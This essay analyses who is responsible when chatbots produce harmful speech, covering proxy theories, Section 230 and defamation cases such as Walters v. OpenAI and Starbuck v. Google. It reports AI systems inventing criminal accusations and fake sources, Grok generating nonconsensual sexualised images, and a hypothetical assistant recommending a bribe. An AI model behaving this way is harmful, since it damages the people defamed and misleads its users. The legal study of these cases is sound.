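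Someone who believes a chatbot may be relying on it as an instrument, like a thermometer. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, rejects both this account and the view that the person is relying on testimony, and proposes a separate category of technology-based belief. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that users are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who speaks. On his view, the output literally means nothing, but users can still gain knowledge from it through "quasi-testimony". Williams and Bayne object that this puts chatbots in the same category as calculators, which differ only in being less convincing props. The theory also does not easily explain the case of Brian Lee's landlord, who may refuse Lee the flat because of a chatbot's accusation and does not think he is pretending.

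Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. On their view, the landlord has no good reason to act on the accusation if nobody accepts responsibility for it. This requirement seems too strict for thermometers, which people reasonably trust because of their record, but more plausible for an accusation of robbery. The landlord cannot check how often a chatbot is right about people like Lee, and if he asks it how it knows, it will generate more text of the same kind.

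### Speaking for a person or a company

If a machine's words must be attributed to someone, the machine may be speaking by proxy, as a press officer speaks for a president. Nickel proposed this years before chatbots like ChatGPT existed, writing about programs such as route planners. He called anything that originates a message, human or not, a "speech actant". A thermometer does not qualify because it contributes only a reading. Translation and summarising programs do not qualify either, because they only pass on what others have written. A route planner qualifies to a considerable degree, because no human may ever have thought of the directions it generates from Amsterdam to Irkutsk.

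Nickel's test resembles the Munich court's reasoning. The court called the AI Overviews Google's own content mainly because they made claims found in none of the linked pages. But originality only shows that the content came from the system. To explain who is acting when a system produces words, Nickel describes a father, Bart, who sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy flour. Lisa chooses the words and the brand, but Bart has to answer for the purchase. Nickel thinks that ultimate responsibility for a system's words can likewise lie with a person or company, or with nobody, but that it would be absurd to assign it to the system. He also foresaw that companies might use this arrangement to escape responsibility. In his example, a program sells airline tickets at outdated prices, and the company then says the sales do not count because it never intended them.

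Later work is stricter about who can be a proxy. According to Ludwig, the person represented (the principal) must authorise the spokesperson, and the audience must understand the arrangement. Green and Michel add that the machine's words must fall within commitments the principal already has. They imagine a German municipality that sends automatic fines to speeding drivers. The municipality is already committed to fining anyone who exceeds the limit, and each letter applies that commitment to one driver. Even so, they doubt that a simple letter-writing system asserts anything. They attribute assertion only to an imaginary police robot that can question drivers and choose between a warning and a fine.

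Williams and Bayne doubt that this extends to general-purpose chatbots, because no one has endorsed in advance whatever they write. They also adopt a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. If a proxy only reads out a script, he is a conduit, and a chatbot does more than that. If he can choose what to say, he is asserting something about his principal's views, and treating a chatbot as this kind of proxy raises the same questions about understanding and intention as before. The dilemma is a problem for anyone trying to explain what the chatbot is doing, but it matters less to a court deciding only whether the words count as the company's, since the law often binds a principal through an agent without examining the agent's thoughts.

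Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, attacks the proxy view more directly. He imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that learns from its owner. The owner can complain to Amazon if it orders socks instead of chocolate, but Löhr thinks the owner cannot reasonably hold Amazon responsible if it wrongly tells him the sun is shining, because nobody at Amazon controlled the sentence and the owner knew the device had to learn. But an assertion creates a duty to the particular person who hears it, and on Löhr's account only the chatbot is left to owe that duty.

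Löhr's Alexa example is less convincing than it looks. The Munich judges held Google responsible for sentences that nobody at Google had chosen, and the publishers knew whom to sue. The Alexa in his example also changes its own neural network as it learns, whereas commercial chatbots mostly adapt to a user by storing information about him, without changing the model the developer trained. His better point is that people don't usually feel they are dealing with a company when they talk to a chatbot, for example when they tell it that it is wrong and it apologizes.

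### How the theories decide the bribery example

On a strict intention-based theory, nobody advises the manager in either version. The assistant has no intentions, and nobody at the software firm or the developer knows about the conversation. The manager does perform speech acts, first when he makes his request and later if he proposes the plan to a colleague or makes the offer. On this theory, Version B contains a suggestion that nobody made. That is awkward, but Salib and others accept it when they deny that anyone communicates through a model's output.

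If having objectives is enough, as Green and Michel believe, the assistant might be an adviser. But its objective in both versions would most naturally be to answer the question, and in version B perhaps also to help win the contract. It would be proposing a bribe as a way to win it, as a ruthless human consultant might.

Under commitment-based theories, the versions differ in what the manager is entitled to rely on. In version A, he has already decided on a bribe, and the output gives him instructions. These need not imply that bribery is a good idea, and they commit a speaker at most to the claim that the plan would work. In version B, the output recommends the bribe, so it has the form of advice under Searle's conditions. Because the manager asked a business assistant a business question, he could fairly complain that the answer was terrible.

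Whether he could complain to the software firm depends on what the firm has authorised. As with Air Canada's chatbot, it makes more sense to ask what kind of question the firm offered the assistant to answer than whether the firm would approve of the answer. The firm surely never authorised anyone to recommend crimes, but if a proxy spoke for his principal only when he said what the principal would approve, no company could ever make a mistake through a proxy. If the kind of question decides the matter, the suggestion in version B is the firm's advice. The plan in version A probably is not, just as a bank clerk who explains money laundering at a customer's request is not giving the bank's advice. This is especially so if the firm had told users that the assistant would not help with crimes.

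This reverses the result of treating the user as the author, which works best in version A and badly in version B. Each theory could therefore be right about part of the example. *Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez, 2026) gives the example of a landlord who sells his property through an estate agent. There too, the same events can include one person's request and another's advice.

Incitement does not fit the commitment approach because it depends on what the speaker wants. A company can be committed to a false statement that none of its staff has read, because others were entitled to rely on it, but their reliance cannot make the company want a riot. If nobody at the company wanted violence and the model cannot want it, a post that calls for violence may move readers towards it without anyone having incited them, at least until a user who does want violence shares the post.

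### Whether the machine itself could be liable

The law could make a machine liable without settling whether it speaks. Ludwig explains that a piece of paper works as a $20 bill because people collectively treat it as one. Similarly, companies have legal personality because the law grants it, and few people think this depends on a company having a mind.

In a resolution on robotics of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to examine whether the most sophisticated autonomous robots could in the long run become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. The other options it listed included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The Parliament was thinking mainly of robots that act in the physical world, but its wording also covered those that deal independently with other people.

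In a 2018 open letter, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected to the European Parliament's proposal for giving robots legal personality. They thought it overestimated what robots could do, and that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model. Giving a robot the legal status of a human being would also give it human rights, and the legal status of a company presupposes people who run it. The Commission did not take up the idea. In October 2020 the Parliament itself proposed liability rules based on the premise that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience.

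The point about companies is the strongest of these objections, and the work on proxy speech supports it. A company can make a promise because someone has authority to promise on its behalf. An electronic person would either have no one with that authority or have such people and add little to existing law. Brian Lee would also gain nothing from a judgment against a chatbot that owns nothing. If the developer had to provide the chatbot with funds or insurance, the developer would be paying, and might also have limited its own liability.

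Such a fund would spare victims from having to work out whether the developer, the deployer or a flaw in the training data was to blame, but compulsory insurance would do the same without creating a new legal person. Criminal punishment is even harder to justify. Butlin and Viebahn's argument about sanctions applies to fines as much as to lost credibility, since neither is bad for a system without interests.

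Löhr would rather extend the concept of responsibility to some chatbots than conclude that they do not speak at all. He means the everyday responsibility that speakers owe each other, which would not compensate Lee. Experiments by Kneer, which Green and Michel cite, suggest that the public may be ready for such a change, because participants were willing to say that a machine had lied and that this was wrong.

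Lawmakers have not agreed on whether AI systems should be legal persons. Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids its public bodies from recognising an AI system as one. In July 2025 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, raised legal personality as a possible but radical option in a discussion paper and made no recommendation. Air Canada's supposed argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity would have needed a law granting the chatbot legal personality. Even then, Moffatt could have collected the damages from the chatbot only if someone had given it money.

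## Section 230: whether the output is someone else's information

An American company would have a better reason than Air Canada to argue that its chatbot is separate from the company, because Section 230 immunity covers only information that someone else provided. When Congress passed the law in 1996, the typical dispute was about a message that a member had posted on a bulletin board, and the board's operator clearly had not written it.

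Under subsection (c)(1), courts may not treat a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". This protection applies only if the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information, and somebody else provided that information.

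A chatbot on a website easily meets the first condition. Henderson and colleagues are less certain about a model that runs entirely on the user's computer, because the Act's definition refers to a server that several users can reach. But a developer could probably meet that definition by having the program check the time online. Whether the second condition is met depends on the claim. A defamation claim always treats the defendant as a publisher, while a defective design claim, like Megan Garcia's, may not.

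Most of the argument about AI concerns the third condition. The Act defines an information content provider as any person or entity responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information. A sentence can therefore have several providers, and a company that is one of them has no immunity for it. A company can't name its own chatbot as the other provider, because a model is neither a person nor, so far, a legal entity.

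### Material contribution and neutral tools

A literal reading of "in part" would leave little immunity, because every forum contributes something to its members' posts, even if it only provides the text box. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit addressed this problem in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website matched people who had a spare room with people who wanted one. Before using it, people had to select their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children from prepared answers. The site then used these answers to decide which listings to show each user. Two housing organisations argued that this broke federal and Californian laws against discrimination.

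The court held that a service helps to develop content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com had done so by requiring the answers and building its search around them. The site kept its immunity for an open comment box, even though some users wrote discriminatory comments there, because it had not asked for such comments. The court contrasted the site with an ordinary search engine, which is a neutral tool even when someone uses it to look for a white roommate, because the discrimination comes entirely from the person searching.

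Another of the court's examples closely fits AI summaries. An editor who shortens a user's post normally keeps his immunity. But if he deletes the "not" from a sentence saying that someone did not steal a work of art, he loses it, because the deletion makes the sentence defamatory.

A defendant can also lose immunity and still win the case. Four years later, the Ninth Circuit decided that the discrimination laws did not apply to choosing a roommate, so the website won.

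### From quoting a page to inventing a claim

Henderson and colleagues place models on a spectrum between a search engine, which retrieves what others have written, and a "creative engine". Suppose Brian Lee's landlord asks four systems whether Lee has ever been in trouble with the police, and each answers that he is a robber.

The first system can only quote, and it repeats a sentence from somebody's blog. This resembles the short extracts that search engines show under each link, for which American courts have consistently granted immunity. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man searched for his own name and found an extract in which it followed the words "indecency with a child". His own case, which had nothing to do with children, came after such a case in a list of Texas court decisions, and Google's program had run the two entries together. The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit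 still found Google immune, because every word came from the linked page.

Henderson and colleagues doubt that Section 230 always protects quotation. In their example, a system was asked what to do during a seizure and quoted a medical website's list of things *not* to do. Every word came from the website, but the system omitted the heading that marked the list as things to avoid. Under the reasoning in *Roommates.com*, this is equivalent to deleting the word "not". That conclusion is hard to reconcile with *O'Kroley*, where running two entries together also created a false meaning. A court could distinguish the cases on the ground that any reader could see the gaps in the *O'Kroley* extract, whereas the seizure answer looked complete.

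The second system summarises the blog post in its own words. The blogger made the accusation, and rewording it does not make it any more false, so the company should usually keep its immunity. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view in *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016) of the star ratings that Yelp calculates from its users' reviews. By contrast, the Munich court in Germany treated rewording as enough to make an overview Google's own content. But a summary can add to the harm by leaving something out, for example if the blogger wrote that the police had suspected Lee and then cleared him, and the summary mentions only the suspicion.

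The third system uses retrieval, as most AI search products do. It finds relevant pages and passes them to the model with the question, and the model writes an answer based on them. One page might say that Brian Lee rents a flat in the town, and another that a man of the same name went to prison for robbery. Both can be true, but if the answer says that the tenant is the robber, neither page's writer has said so. Henderson and colleagues warn that a link may make this worse, because the accusation then seems to come from a reliable source.

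The fourth system has no pages to work from and invents the robbery. No one else provided the information, so there is little for the immunity to cover.

Immunity therefore probably ends somewhere within the third case. A court would have to check, for each claim in the answer, whether a retrieved page contained what made the claim unlawful. The company would be immune for an accusation it had passed on, but not for one the model had put together. The company is also the party best able to show which pages the model received. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), advice to platforms from the law firm Crowell & Moring, recommends labelling AI text and keeping records of how it derives from what users wrote.

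### How training and hosting change the analysis

A company that wanted as much immunity as possible would build a system that only quotes. Its training method would also matter. Henderson and colleagues think that paying contractors to write example answers makes a developer look more like a company writing for its own website. Ratings that users give without direction from the company are more clearly third-party content. But relying on users alone is risky. In 2016, people taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. The law may therefore give developers an incentive to choose the less safe training method.

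That incentive may be weaker than it looks. Under the material contribution test, a court should ask whether the contractors' work helped make the particular output unlawful. If they taught the model to refuse requests for bribery plans, they contributed nothing to a plan that it wrote anyway. Their work would matter more if the company had told them to reward helpful answers to every request, including criminal ones.

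Section 230 may also protect the deployer better than the developer. Henderson and colleagues think that a service that merely hosts other companies' models is probably immune, even if the models' creators are not. The software firm that sells the procurement manager his assistant could argue that the developer provided the suggestion of a bribe. It would not matter whose name was on the screen, although that counted for a lot in the German cases. But the firm would lose this argument if its own standing instructions or fine-tuning had led to the suggestion.

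Working closely with the developer could also put Section 230 immunity at risk. Goldman, in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, reports a 2025 ruling by the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit against EZ Lynk, which runs a kind of app store for car software. The government alleged that EZ Lynk had collaborated with the makers of programs that defeat emission controls, and the court thought that this, if true, was a material contribution. Goldman objects that all app stores work with the people who make their apps.

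The Act protects users as well as services, so it could help the landlord. Courts have granted immunity to people who repost somebody else's message, though not for what they add. Goldman's roundup includes a Missouri state senator who reposted a false claim about a shooting and added a comment, and the court refused him immunity for the comment. If the landlord copied the chatbot's accusation into an online post without comment, he could argue that the AI company had provided it. His claim to immunity would be stronger if the company's own claim were weak. He would have more difficulty if he had asked the chatbot for evidence that Lee was a robber, since he would then have helped to develop the accusation.

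### The case for and against immunity

Section 230's co-authors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have both said that it does not cover chatbots. Cox, a former Republican congressman, told Reason that a service has to stay out of creating the content to have immunity. Courts give little weight to what legislators say about a law after it passes, but Cox's point follows closely from the statute's words "in whole or in part".

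Opponents of immunity also cite a remark Justice Gorsuch made in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendation of terrorist videos. He said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", and that this "is not protected". He was setting out a premise for a question to a lawyer rather than giving a considered opinion, and went on to say "let's assume that's right". The Court then disposed of the case without interpreting Section 230.

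Gorsuch took his verbs from the Act, which counts suppliers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" among the providers of interactive computer services, and also mentions software that translates. Congress evidently did not think that a company gives up its protection just by offering such tools. That is a good argument for immunity when a model translates a pasted letter or condenses a review, but it doesn't cover a claim that the model adds to the original.

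Those who favour at least partial immunity, such as the lawyer Jess Miers, argue that a model's output recombines third-party information, because the model learned everything it can write from other people's text. But a newspaper columnist also learned to write by reading others, and his columns are still his own. According to an article in the Daily Journal, the argument should fail whenever the plaintiff can prove that the falsehood did not exist in any form before the chatbot generated it. That could be hard to prove, because Lee cannot search the training data. But Section 230 is a defence, so it would make sense to require the developer to identify the source.

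A ruling on data brokers also weakens the recombination argument. LiveRamp collected information about people from many places and sold profiles of them. In July 2025 a federal court in California held that LiveRamp was at least partly responsible for creating the profiles. If a company becomes a content provider by assembling other people's facts into a profile, it should also become one when it assembles their phrases into a new accusation.

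The other argument for immunity is that the user supplies the prompt. It is strongest when a user works hard to get around a company's safeguards, a case Miers raises in Reason. Goldman suggests there that the model and user create the output together. That seems a fair description of many conversations, but it is an awkward basis for immunity, because someone who creates content with another person has created it "in part". The company would have to show that its share had nothing to do with the illegality.

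In version A of the bribery example, if an honest bidder sued the software firm, the firm could argue that the criminal purpose came entirely from the manager, just as the discrimination came from the person who used a search engine to look for a white roommate. But a search engine only finds what exists, and the assistant wrote the details that turned the manager's wish into a plan. The argument is hopeless in version B because the manager's prompt contained nothing unlawful.

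### Rulings on advertisements and moderation

The first rulings on generative AI concern advertisements. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest sued over Facebook advertisements that used his likeness to promote scams. The federal court for the Northern District of California let the case continue because Forrest alleged that Meta's advertising software had helped determine what the advertisements looked like. The court left for later the factual question of whether Meta had contributed enough to lose immunity.

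Another judge of that court came closer to the question about chatbots in *Bouck v. Meta*, decided on 24 March 2026. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) describes the scheme. Fraudsters advertised investment groups on Facebook and Instagram, persuaded members to buy cheap Chinese shares, and sold their own once the price had risen. According to the investors, if someone entered a promise of enormous weekly returns into Advantage+ Creative, Meta's tool for advertisers, it produced a batch of advertisements with that promise and with new text and pictures. Judge Richard Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written this without the fraudsters' input, "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

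On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, which involved the same kind of fraud. These plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, not that its AI had helped to write them. He held that tools for distributing content were neutral, and that the fraudsters alone had chosen to misuse them. The judge, the company and the type of scam were the same in both cases. The results differed because the plaintiffs in the other case alleged that Meta's software had generated some of the false statements.

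Seeborg relied on the investors' allegations, which nobody has yet proved. If other courts follow him, a company whose model adds false claims of its own will not be immune just because a user wrote the prompt. Goldman reads the decision as suggesting that Section 230 has limited application to model output that isn't a verbatim copy. That reading may be too broad, because Seeborg still asked whether the added text was part of the illegality. Meta should keep its immunity if an AI tool only corrected the fraudsters' spelling.

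Less than three months after the investors got past Section 230, Seeborg dismissed their case on 11 June under a federal statute that bars many group lawsuits under state law over false statements about securities. The statute applied because the investors had argued that Meta helped to make false statements, the same argument that had got them past Section 230. In July another judge dismissed two similar suits for the same reason. Like Roommates.com, Meta won the case despite losing the argument about immunity.

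Companies have done better when they use AI only to moderate what users post. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the same California court held X immune from claims over a suspended account, although X had allegedly used an AI system to select it for suspension (Morrison Foerster, 2025). This fits the other rulings because the suspended user had written the posts and the AI had added nothing to them.

Recommendations are more contested. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit refused TikTok immunity for recommending a dangerous-challenge video to a child. The court regarded the selection of videos as TikTok's own expression, so the recommendation was not just someone else's information. Two other appeals courts had treated recommendations as neutral in 2019.

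*Anderson* suggests a trade-off in which a company loses immunity for whatever it claims as its own speech. In August 2026, however, a federal judge in California said that personalised feeds were not the platforms' speech, comparing them to a mirror of the users' interests. Crowell & Moring concluded that companies whose products add new AI text might lose both Section 230 immunity and First Amendment protection. Losing both would be harsh but not contradictory, because Section 230 immunity depends on whether *another* person provided the information. If nobody speaks through a model, as Salib believes, its developer has no other provider to point to.

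### Chatbots, Grok and the defendants who have not used the defence

No American court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers, and Crowell & Moring still described the question as open in August 2026. Lawsuits over images generated by Grok, xAI's chatbot, raise the same legal issue and may produce an answer. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) reports on a suit by four people who say that Grok generated sexualised pictures of them without their consent. Three of them had posted ordinary photos on X. Other users could then tag Grok in a reply and tell it to remove the person's clothes, and Grok posted the result publicly.

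xAI could argue that the users who gave these instructions were responsible for the pictures. But the original photos were harmless, and what made the results unlawful was exactly what Grok added. That looks like *Bouck*, with a more obvious contribution by the software. X would have a much better claim to immunity if a user had made such a picture elsewhere and uploaded it. The judge is P. Casey Pitts, who also decided *Forrest*. So far he has dealt only with preliminary matters, and Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that he refused to halt the case or send it to Texas.

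Three teenagers from Tennessee brought a similar suit in March 2026. In *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, Miller (2026) expects this suit to test Section 230 too. xAI has also challenged a Minnesota law that bans such image tools. On 4 September, a federal judge refused to suspend the law because, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026), xAI had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. He therefore did not have to decide who creates the images.

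Character.AI did not claim Section 230 immunity in its litigation over teenage users, and neither did OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case it won on other grounds. A critic of Character.AI told Fortune (2025) that the company's decision was a kind of recognition that the defence probably would not work. The companies may also have had tactical reasons. Losing on Section 230 would create a precedent that later plaintiffs could cite, and Character.AI would have had to argue that its characters' words were someone else's information while defending them as protected speech.

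The defence has also become less valuable. Its main attraction was that it could end a case before the expensive exchange of evidence. The Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* on 10 August 2026 that a company cannot appeal immediately when a judge rejects its Section 230 defence. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that services will have to fight long and costly lawsuits that Section 230 should have ended. The ruling also means that it could be years before an appeals court considers whether Section 230 protects chatbots, because most cases settle first, as Garcia's did.

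### Bills to exclude AI

Congress could settle the matter by amending the Act. In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. It would have removed the immunity from civil claims and criminal charges whenever the underlying conduct involved a service using or providing generative AI. The Senate never voted on the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. No exclusion for AI appears to have become law since. In August 2026 the law firm Crowell & Moring expected courts to have to address the question soon.

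The sponsors presented their bill as a clarification. Henderson and colleagues note that the need for a clarification suggests Section 230 might otherwise protect AI. A court could draw the same inference from the bill's failure, though that failure is weak evidence because Congress fails to pass most bills.

The bill was also broader than its purpose required. A forum that used a language model to translate its members' posts would have been "using" generative AI, and might have lost its immunity for a libel that a member wrote and the model translated correctly. The material contribution test would protect the forum and still leave a developer liable for an accusation its model had invented. But it would be slower and less predictable than a flat exclusion, because a court would have to examine each output. Lee would have to win the argument over material contribution before he could try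 to prove defamation.

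## Defamation: whose knowledge and whose fault count

Even if Section 230 does not protect the developer, Brian Lee must prove every element of defamation. The law firm memorandum *Defamation in the AI Era* (Quinn Emanuel, 2026) lists four: publication to a third party, a false statement of fact about the plaintiff, fault, and harm to the plaintiff's reputation.

If the law treats the company as the speaker, one reader, such as Lee's landlord, is enough for publication. Finding that reader is the practical problem. When a newspaper prints an accusation, anyone can buy a copy, and courts presume that somebody read it. A chatbot writes its answer for one user, who may never mention it to Lee. If Lee asks the chatbot the same question, he may get a different answer from the one the landlord received.

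A model can also attach true facts to the wrong person. Microsoft's Bing described Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, and used the word "However" to connect that description to the eighteen-year sentence of Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. The educator sued for $25 million, but in October 2024 the court sent the case to arbitration, so it may never produce a published ruling.

Companies seldom dispute that such statements are false, but argue that no sensible reader would take a model's output as a statement of fact, or that nobody at the company was at fault. Fault is the harder element for plaintiffs. A private person like Lee generally has to show negligence, and a public figure has to show actual malice. Quinn Emanuel finds it implausible that a program predicting the next word "knew" the word was false. The plaintiff therefore has to look for a person at the company who was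 at fault, and usually nobody there has seen the sentence.

### Volokh's argument for liability

The law professor Eugene Volokh (2023) offers a way around this difficulty in *Large Libel Models?*, where he argues that a company can be liable for its model's false statements even though no human composed them. He does not claim that the model has a mind. In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a post on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, he concedes that AI programs are not expressing themselves, but he thinks their output deserves as much First Amendment protection as the *New York Times*. He would also hold AI companies to the same libel law as the newspaper.

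Volokh looks for fault in what the company's staff did before and after release. Before release, they may have been negligent in designing the product, for example by leaving out a check that the quotations the model attributes to newspapers exist. A private plaintiff could sue on that basis. Volokh admits that lay judges and juries would then have to evaluate complicated claims about which designs are feasible, as they already do with cars and medicines.

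After release, complaints matter most because the developer's staff can learn from them that a claim is false. Nobody at the developer can know in advance that the model will call Lee a robber. But if Lee sends the staff proof that the claim is false and they don't try to block it, they know it is false the next time the model generates it. A public figure could use that knowledge to prove actual malice without proving anything about the model's state of mind.

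Quinn Emanuel objects that the law traditionally measures fault at the time of publication. This rule helps an AI company much less than a book publisher, because the publisher cannot recall copies already sold, while the model writes a new statement for every user. Lee's letter may come too late for the model's statement to one landlord but in time for its statement to the next.

Volokh also denies that a warning about errors gives a company immunity. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models*, he points out that a disclaimer cannot work as a contractual waiver, since at most it waives the rights of the users who accept it. Lee has not accepted it. In Reason's *Large Libel Models*, a collection of his posts, Volokh adds that a statement can be defamatory even if readers realise there is a considerable risk of error. This seems right, because a landlord who thinks the chatbot is correct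 four times out of five has reason enough to choose another tenant.

### Walters v. OpenAI

*Defamation in the AI Age* (Lambert, 2025) describes *Walters v. OpenAI* as the first known thoroughly reasoned American decision on defamation by AI. Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio programmes and campaigns for gun rights. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT answered that the complaint accused Walters of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its funds. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of either.

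The Georgia court refused to dismiss his claim in January 2024, without giving reasons. After the parties had exchanged evidence, Judge Tracie Cason gave judgment for OpenAI on 19 May 2025 without a trial. She relied on three grounds, each enough to defeat the claim.

#### The reader and the warnings

Judge Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have understood the output as stating "actual facts". ChatGPT's responses had included warnings that it could not open the document he had linked and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. OpenAI also warned of errors in its terms of use. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT makes things up. He had the real complaint at hand and established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false. He was also a board member of the foundation whose money Walters had supposedly taken. The judge added that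 Riehl had not believed the output, so it had not conveyed a defamatory meaning to him.

Almost all of this reasoning depends on who Riehl was. Lee's landlord has no court file to check the chatbot's answer against and may never have seen it invent anything. The only part that applies to every user is the general warning in the terms of use. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, observes that suits of this kind would be pointless if such warnings were enough. Judge Cason did not have to hold that warnings alone are enough, because she considered them together with what Riehl knew.

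#### No fault

On negligence, Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would make false statements. The judge replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would then be liable for every error however much care it had taken. Newspapers also know that some errors will get past them. Her answer does not rule out Volokh's narrower claim, that a company was negligent in failing to use a particular safeguard, but Walters had no expert to make that case.

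The judge also classed Walters as a limited-purpose public figure, someone prominent in a particular public controversy who must prove actual malice for statements connected with it. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had gone to "great lengths" to reduce false output, and Walters did not rebut this. The judge concluded that OpenAI had not acted with actual malice.

The conclusion fits the facts, since Walters offered no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had reason to expect the accusation. OpenAI's general efforts are a weaker reason for it, because a newspaper with excellent fact-checkers can still print a story that its editor knows is false. Goldman's blog raises a related doubt about negligence. If courts measure care by industry practice, a company as large as OpenAI will nearly always meet the standard, because it largely sets that practice.

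#### No recoverable damages

Walters admitted under oath that he had suffered no loss and was not seeking compensation for any. The law presumes harm from some serious accusations, but his admission rebutted the presumption. Georgia law allows punitive damages only if the plaintiff has requested a retraction, which Walters never did. Because the accusation involved a matter of public concern, both presumed and punitive damages would also have required actual malice.

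According to Lambert, another case could come out differently if many people received or believed the output, if the victim had warned the company, or if he could prove financial loss.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, says he warned two companies. One was Meta, which he sued in April 2025 over fabricated claims that he had taken part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 and had denied the Holocaust, alleging that it had ignored his repeated complaints. They settled that August on undisclosed terms, though Quinn Emanuel cites reports that Meta agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI. The settlement suggests that a record of ignored complaints gives a plaintiff some leverage, but it decided no legal question.

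In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google in Delaware for $15 million. On 24 July 2026, in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case. The opinion lists 22 outputs from Google's AI products, dated from 14 August to 17 October 2025. Many accuse Starbuck of sexual misconduct, several attribute a criminal record to him, and four connect him with the Capitol riot. Starbuck says all 22 are fabricated and that the AI generated fake sources to support them. Google does not contend that any of the outputs is true.

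Google assumed, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory, and the parties argued only about publication, actual malice and damages. Judge Adams therefore took no position on whether an AI output can be defamatory, and referred to the "murky waters" of defamation law in this area. The ruling is not authority for the view that Google speaks through its models.

Starbuck also had a very low standard to meet. In Delaware a complaint survives if success is possible, whereas federal courts require success to be plausible. The judge had to accept Starbuck's factual allegations, including vague ones if they gave Google fair notice of the claim, and draw reasonable inferences in his favour. Google argued that he had to plead actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, but the judge answered that this standard applies to the proof, after both sides have gathered evidence.

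#### The alleged 2,843,917 recipients

Google objected that Starbuck had not said who received the 22 outputs. He alleged that his children and colleagues were among the recipients, and that two people had approached him in 2025 about output they had received from Google's AI. He also alleged that the AI had provided false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, a figure that came from the AI itself. Google pointed out that most of the complaint describes the AI as constantly wrong about Starbuck, yet the complaint also relies on the AI's output as evidence.

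Judge Adams replied that it was at least possible that the AI tracks its users and had counted correctly. If so, other people had received something false about Starbuck, and the judge inferred that at least some of them had received the outputs in the complaint. That is a lot to infer from one doubtful number, and the judge warned that Starbuck may find publication hard to prove later.

The judge also declined to consider Google's disclaimers, because the complaint did not mention any and nothing before the court showed which users had seen which disclaimers. Google relied on *Walters*, but in that case Judge Cason had evidence about a particular reader and the warnings he had received. Part of Judge Cason's reasoning would also fail in Delaware, where a plaintiff need not prove that the reader believed the statement. The results are easy to reconcile, since Walters's claim also survived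 a motion to dismiss.

#### Whose knowledge counts

For this motion the parties agreed that Starbuck is a public figure, so he has to prove actual malice. When the defendant is an organisation, courts require that the state of mind be "brought home" to the people in it who were responsible for the publication. It is not enough that someone else in the organisation knew the truth. At a newspaper, the responsible person might be the reporter who wrote the story or the editor who approved it. Nobody at Google approved the 22 outputs, so Starbuck has to find someone who knew what the models were writing about him and was responsible for dealing with it.

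He relies on a series of warnings. In December 2023 he complained on the social network X, tagging Google's chief executive, that the company's earlier chatbot, Bard, had linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him that day. Two months later he complained publicly again, and the employee wrote that she had tried to help him without success and had resigned. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that Google's spokesman later said the suit mostly concerned Bard errors the company had "addressed in 2023". That is hard to reconcile with a list of outputs from 2025. But the early complaints are weak evidence about those outputs, because they concerned different statements by an older product. Judge Adams gave them some weight because Google had merged Bard into Gemini, its current model, and the two might share a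 flaw.

The better evidence is two letters, dated 31 July and 12 August 2025, that Google's legal department received before the first of the 22 outputs. Although neither side gave the court copies, Judge Adams thought it possible that the letters identified the same false claims and reached people who could have corrected them but did nothing. Google objected that its lawyers are not the staff responsible for what the AI writes. The judge was not convinced that the legal department falls outside that group, because managing such a system is "certainly a team effort".

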